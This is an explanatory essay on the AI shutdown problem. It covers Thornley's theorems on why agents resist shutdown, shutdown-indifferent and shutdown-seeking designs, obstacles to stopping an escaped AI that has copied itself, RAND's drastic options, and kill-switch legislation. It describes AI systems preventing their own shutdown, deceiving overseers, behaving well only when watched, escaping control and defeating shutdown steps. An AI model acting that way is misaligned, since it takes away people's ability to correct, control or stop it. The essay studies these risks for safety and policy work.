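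The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that help explain why this is hard. In Thornley's version of the problem, the goal is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first theorem, which Thorstad sets out in detail, assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways, that it plans ahead, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button except for its effects. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what would happen afterward.

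Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 10% chance that someone presses it, so the agent's expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If it can cut that chance to 1%, its expected value rises to 9.94. The agent would have no reason to interfere only if it valued the two outcomes equally.

Even if an agent loses something by interfering with its shutdown button, that may not deter it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of interrupting AI agents, explains that the theorems show a trade-off, because some of the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, also give it more reason to tamper with the button. Suppose blocking the button reduces an agent's output by 5 units of work today but adds 1 unit on each later day. An agent that looks 3 days ahead would lose 2 units by blocking it, while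 one that looks 100 days ahead would gain 95. Companies want agents that can manage long projects, and an AI that designs its successors would have to plan over many months.

Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the AI to stop. He compares the AI to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request also carries information. An AI might value carrying on at 10, a catastrophe at −1,000 and shutdown at 0. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and it should prefer to shut down.

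This works if the AI cares about catastrophe and trusts the people who warn it. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects otherwise has to give reasons, since an AI might not do everything people want and still be unwilling to destroy them. He compares it to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him. That is a fair criticism of the theorem. But people rely on their dogs because they know a lot about dogs, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find out what an advanced AI cares about.

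Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would try to do as well as possible in a short run or a long one but would not prefer the long run, so it would have no reason to prevent shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where they collected coins and could press a button to change how long the game lasted. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

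The method makes agents less useful when more time would help. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 99 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 99, but Thornley's agent chooses each half the time and averages 50. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for solving a problem whose size is unclear. The sacrifice may be worthwhile for an AI that controls important systems, but a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to make it voluntarily.

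*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's final goal. It argues that such a system would work as a tripwire, because if it became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to turn itself off. The system might also manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than critics believe.

All of these proposals require developers to control an AI's goals, which they can't yet do reliably. If AI systems take over the design of their successors, people would also have to check that each new system still had the intended goals, or trust its predecessor to check.

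### What people would have to switch off

People could try to shut down even an AI that resists, but they would have to reach every running copy. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. For now, developers can stop these models fairly easily because they control the software and know where it runs. OpenAI says it can stop its research models in under a minute.

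A developer can't shut down every copy of a model once someone else has the weights, whether they were stolen or the developer published them. The weights are also quick to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 2.2 hours.

A copy of an AI system can run only where there are suitable chips, but running a model takes much less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. If a system ran at 100 sites and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

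Colgan and colleagues describe six steps for stopping a system that has escaped control, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer, or the business using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
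| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Order networks to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut off its electricity | A power company or the government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

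The last step is what most people imagine by "unplugging" an AI. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on computers that people can identify, when the companies involved can't or won't stop it. Even then, they conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly. The realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Data centres also have backup generators and batteries to keep them running when the grid fails, and these did so in two recent events.

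Having six possible steps may offer less protection than it seems to, because a capable system could cause several of them to fail. It could deceive the people in charge, send them false records so that they saw no reason to act, or take over the computers that carry out their orders. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that several failures at once would be a hostile system's aim rather than bad luck. If each step had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail less than 0.1% of the time, but the failures would not be independent if one system were causing them.

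Stopping self-improvement may be easier than shutting down every copy of a system. Training a frontier successor takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. If governments shut down all the large data centres, surviving copies could still do harm, but they would find it much harder to build a more capable system. Such shutdowns would become less effective as better software let developers train frontier models with fewer chips, and recursive self-improvement could speed up that change.

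### Last-resort measures

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, shutting down individual data centres might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined three drastic options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

**Nuclear explosions in space** could damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. A strong pulse can put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long. But each pulse would be near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and data centres might be among the better-protected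 targets. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

**Shutting down the internet** would make it harder for the AI to copy itself or coordinate its copies. One method is to disrupt the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. That directory depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, so most lookups would not fail until about a day later, and a capable AI could keep its own list of addresses. Another method is to make the largest network providers stop telling other networks how to reach them, but most of those providers are probably outside the United States.

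People could also physically shut down the internet's main junctions. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread. People would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled to operate.

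**Using other AI against a rogue AI** would do less direct damage. One kind of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This second kind might have an advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But it might need as much freedom as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

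Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so it is especially important to prevent a crisis and for governments to plan together before one happens. The study deliberately leaves out local measures and anything that requires long negotiations, so it doesn't show that people would be helpless. Vermeer says that cutting power to a particular data centre or region would probably be better when people know where the AI is. The drastic options are for a system that has already spread, and they seem least likely to work against the kind of system that RSI might produce. A very capable AI would be more likely to find other routes through a damaged network, for example, or to defeat the program hunting it.

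### Would people use the switch?

Even if a highly capable system has a working off switch, people may be unwilling to use it, partly because they depend on AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

The more people depend on an AI system, the more evidence of danger they need before a shutdown seems worthwhile. In the earlier example, a pause that caused a loss of 10 units and was certain to prevent a loss of 1,000 was worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe passed 1%. If hospitals, banks and power companies have come to rely on the system, shutting it down might cause a loss of 200, and the probability would have to pass 20%. People could therefore become less willing to shut AI down while it is becoming more dangerous.

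More precise switches would help. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that an emergency stop can affect a single chip or a whole data centre, one internet address or many. Broader stops cause more disruption, so officials should look for the narrowest one that would work. They need to know where the problem comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them, and how to tell whether the shutdown has succeeded. Stopping an AI that has escaped without its operator's knowledge is likely to require broader measures than stopping a criminal who is misusing a commercial model.

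Officials may not agree on what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the American president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. The same problem arose on a small scale in the Hugging Face incident, when the company disclosed the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A more capable system could leave evidence pointing to a foreign government, or behave well whenever it expected to be watched.

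Rivalry between countries is another reason to leave the system on. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. According to the headline, the objection was that Britain would be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States. An American official could say the same about China. Governments could hesitate more after RSI, because even a short shutdown might give up a lot of progress. An international agreement to pause would reduce the fear of falling behind, but countries would have to negotiate it beforehand.

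It is also unclear who could order a shutdown. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined in the bill as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

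That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover recursive self-improvement, because a company that told its AI to build a successor would have intended that result. Officials might then have to wait until the successor did something dangerous. The bill had not passed by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January.

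In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that proposals for government shutdown powers leave it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they could shut off, and when they would be justified. A government could use a broad power to punish a company it disliked, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could cause great damage even if no AI had gone rogue. Courts and second opinions would guard against both, but they would slow the response. If a judge took three days to approve an order, a system that could copy itself in 2.2 hours could make more than 30 copies one after another, and far more if the copies also made copies.

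Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* likewise asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures, which regular drills would do.

Some industries avoid much of the delay by deciding in advance when to shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A developer could similarly set its computers to stop a training run if an AI disabled a monitor or started an unauthorised copy of itself. This would work best while people still understood the monitoring system and could keep the AI from changing it. A trigger based on the pace of self-improvement would be much harder to use, because even researchers with access to a company's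 internal data have struggled to measure that pace.
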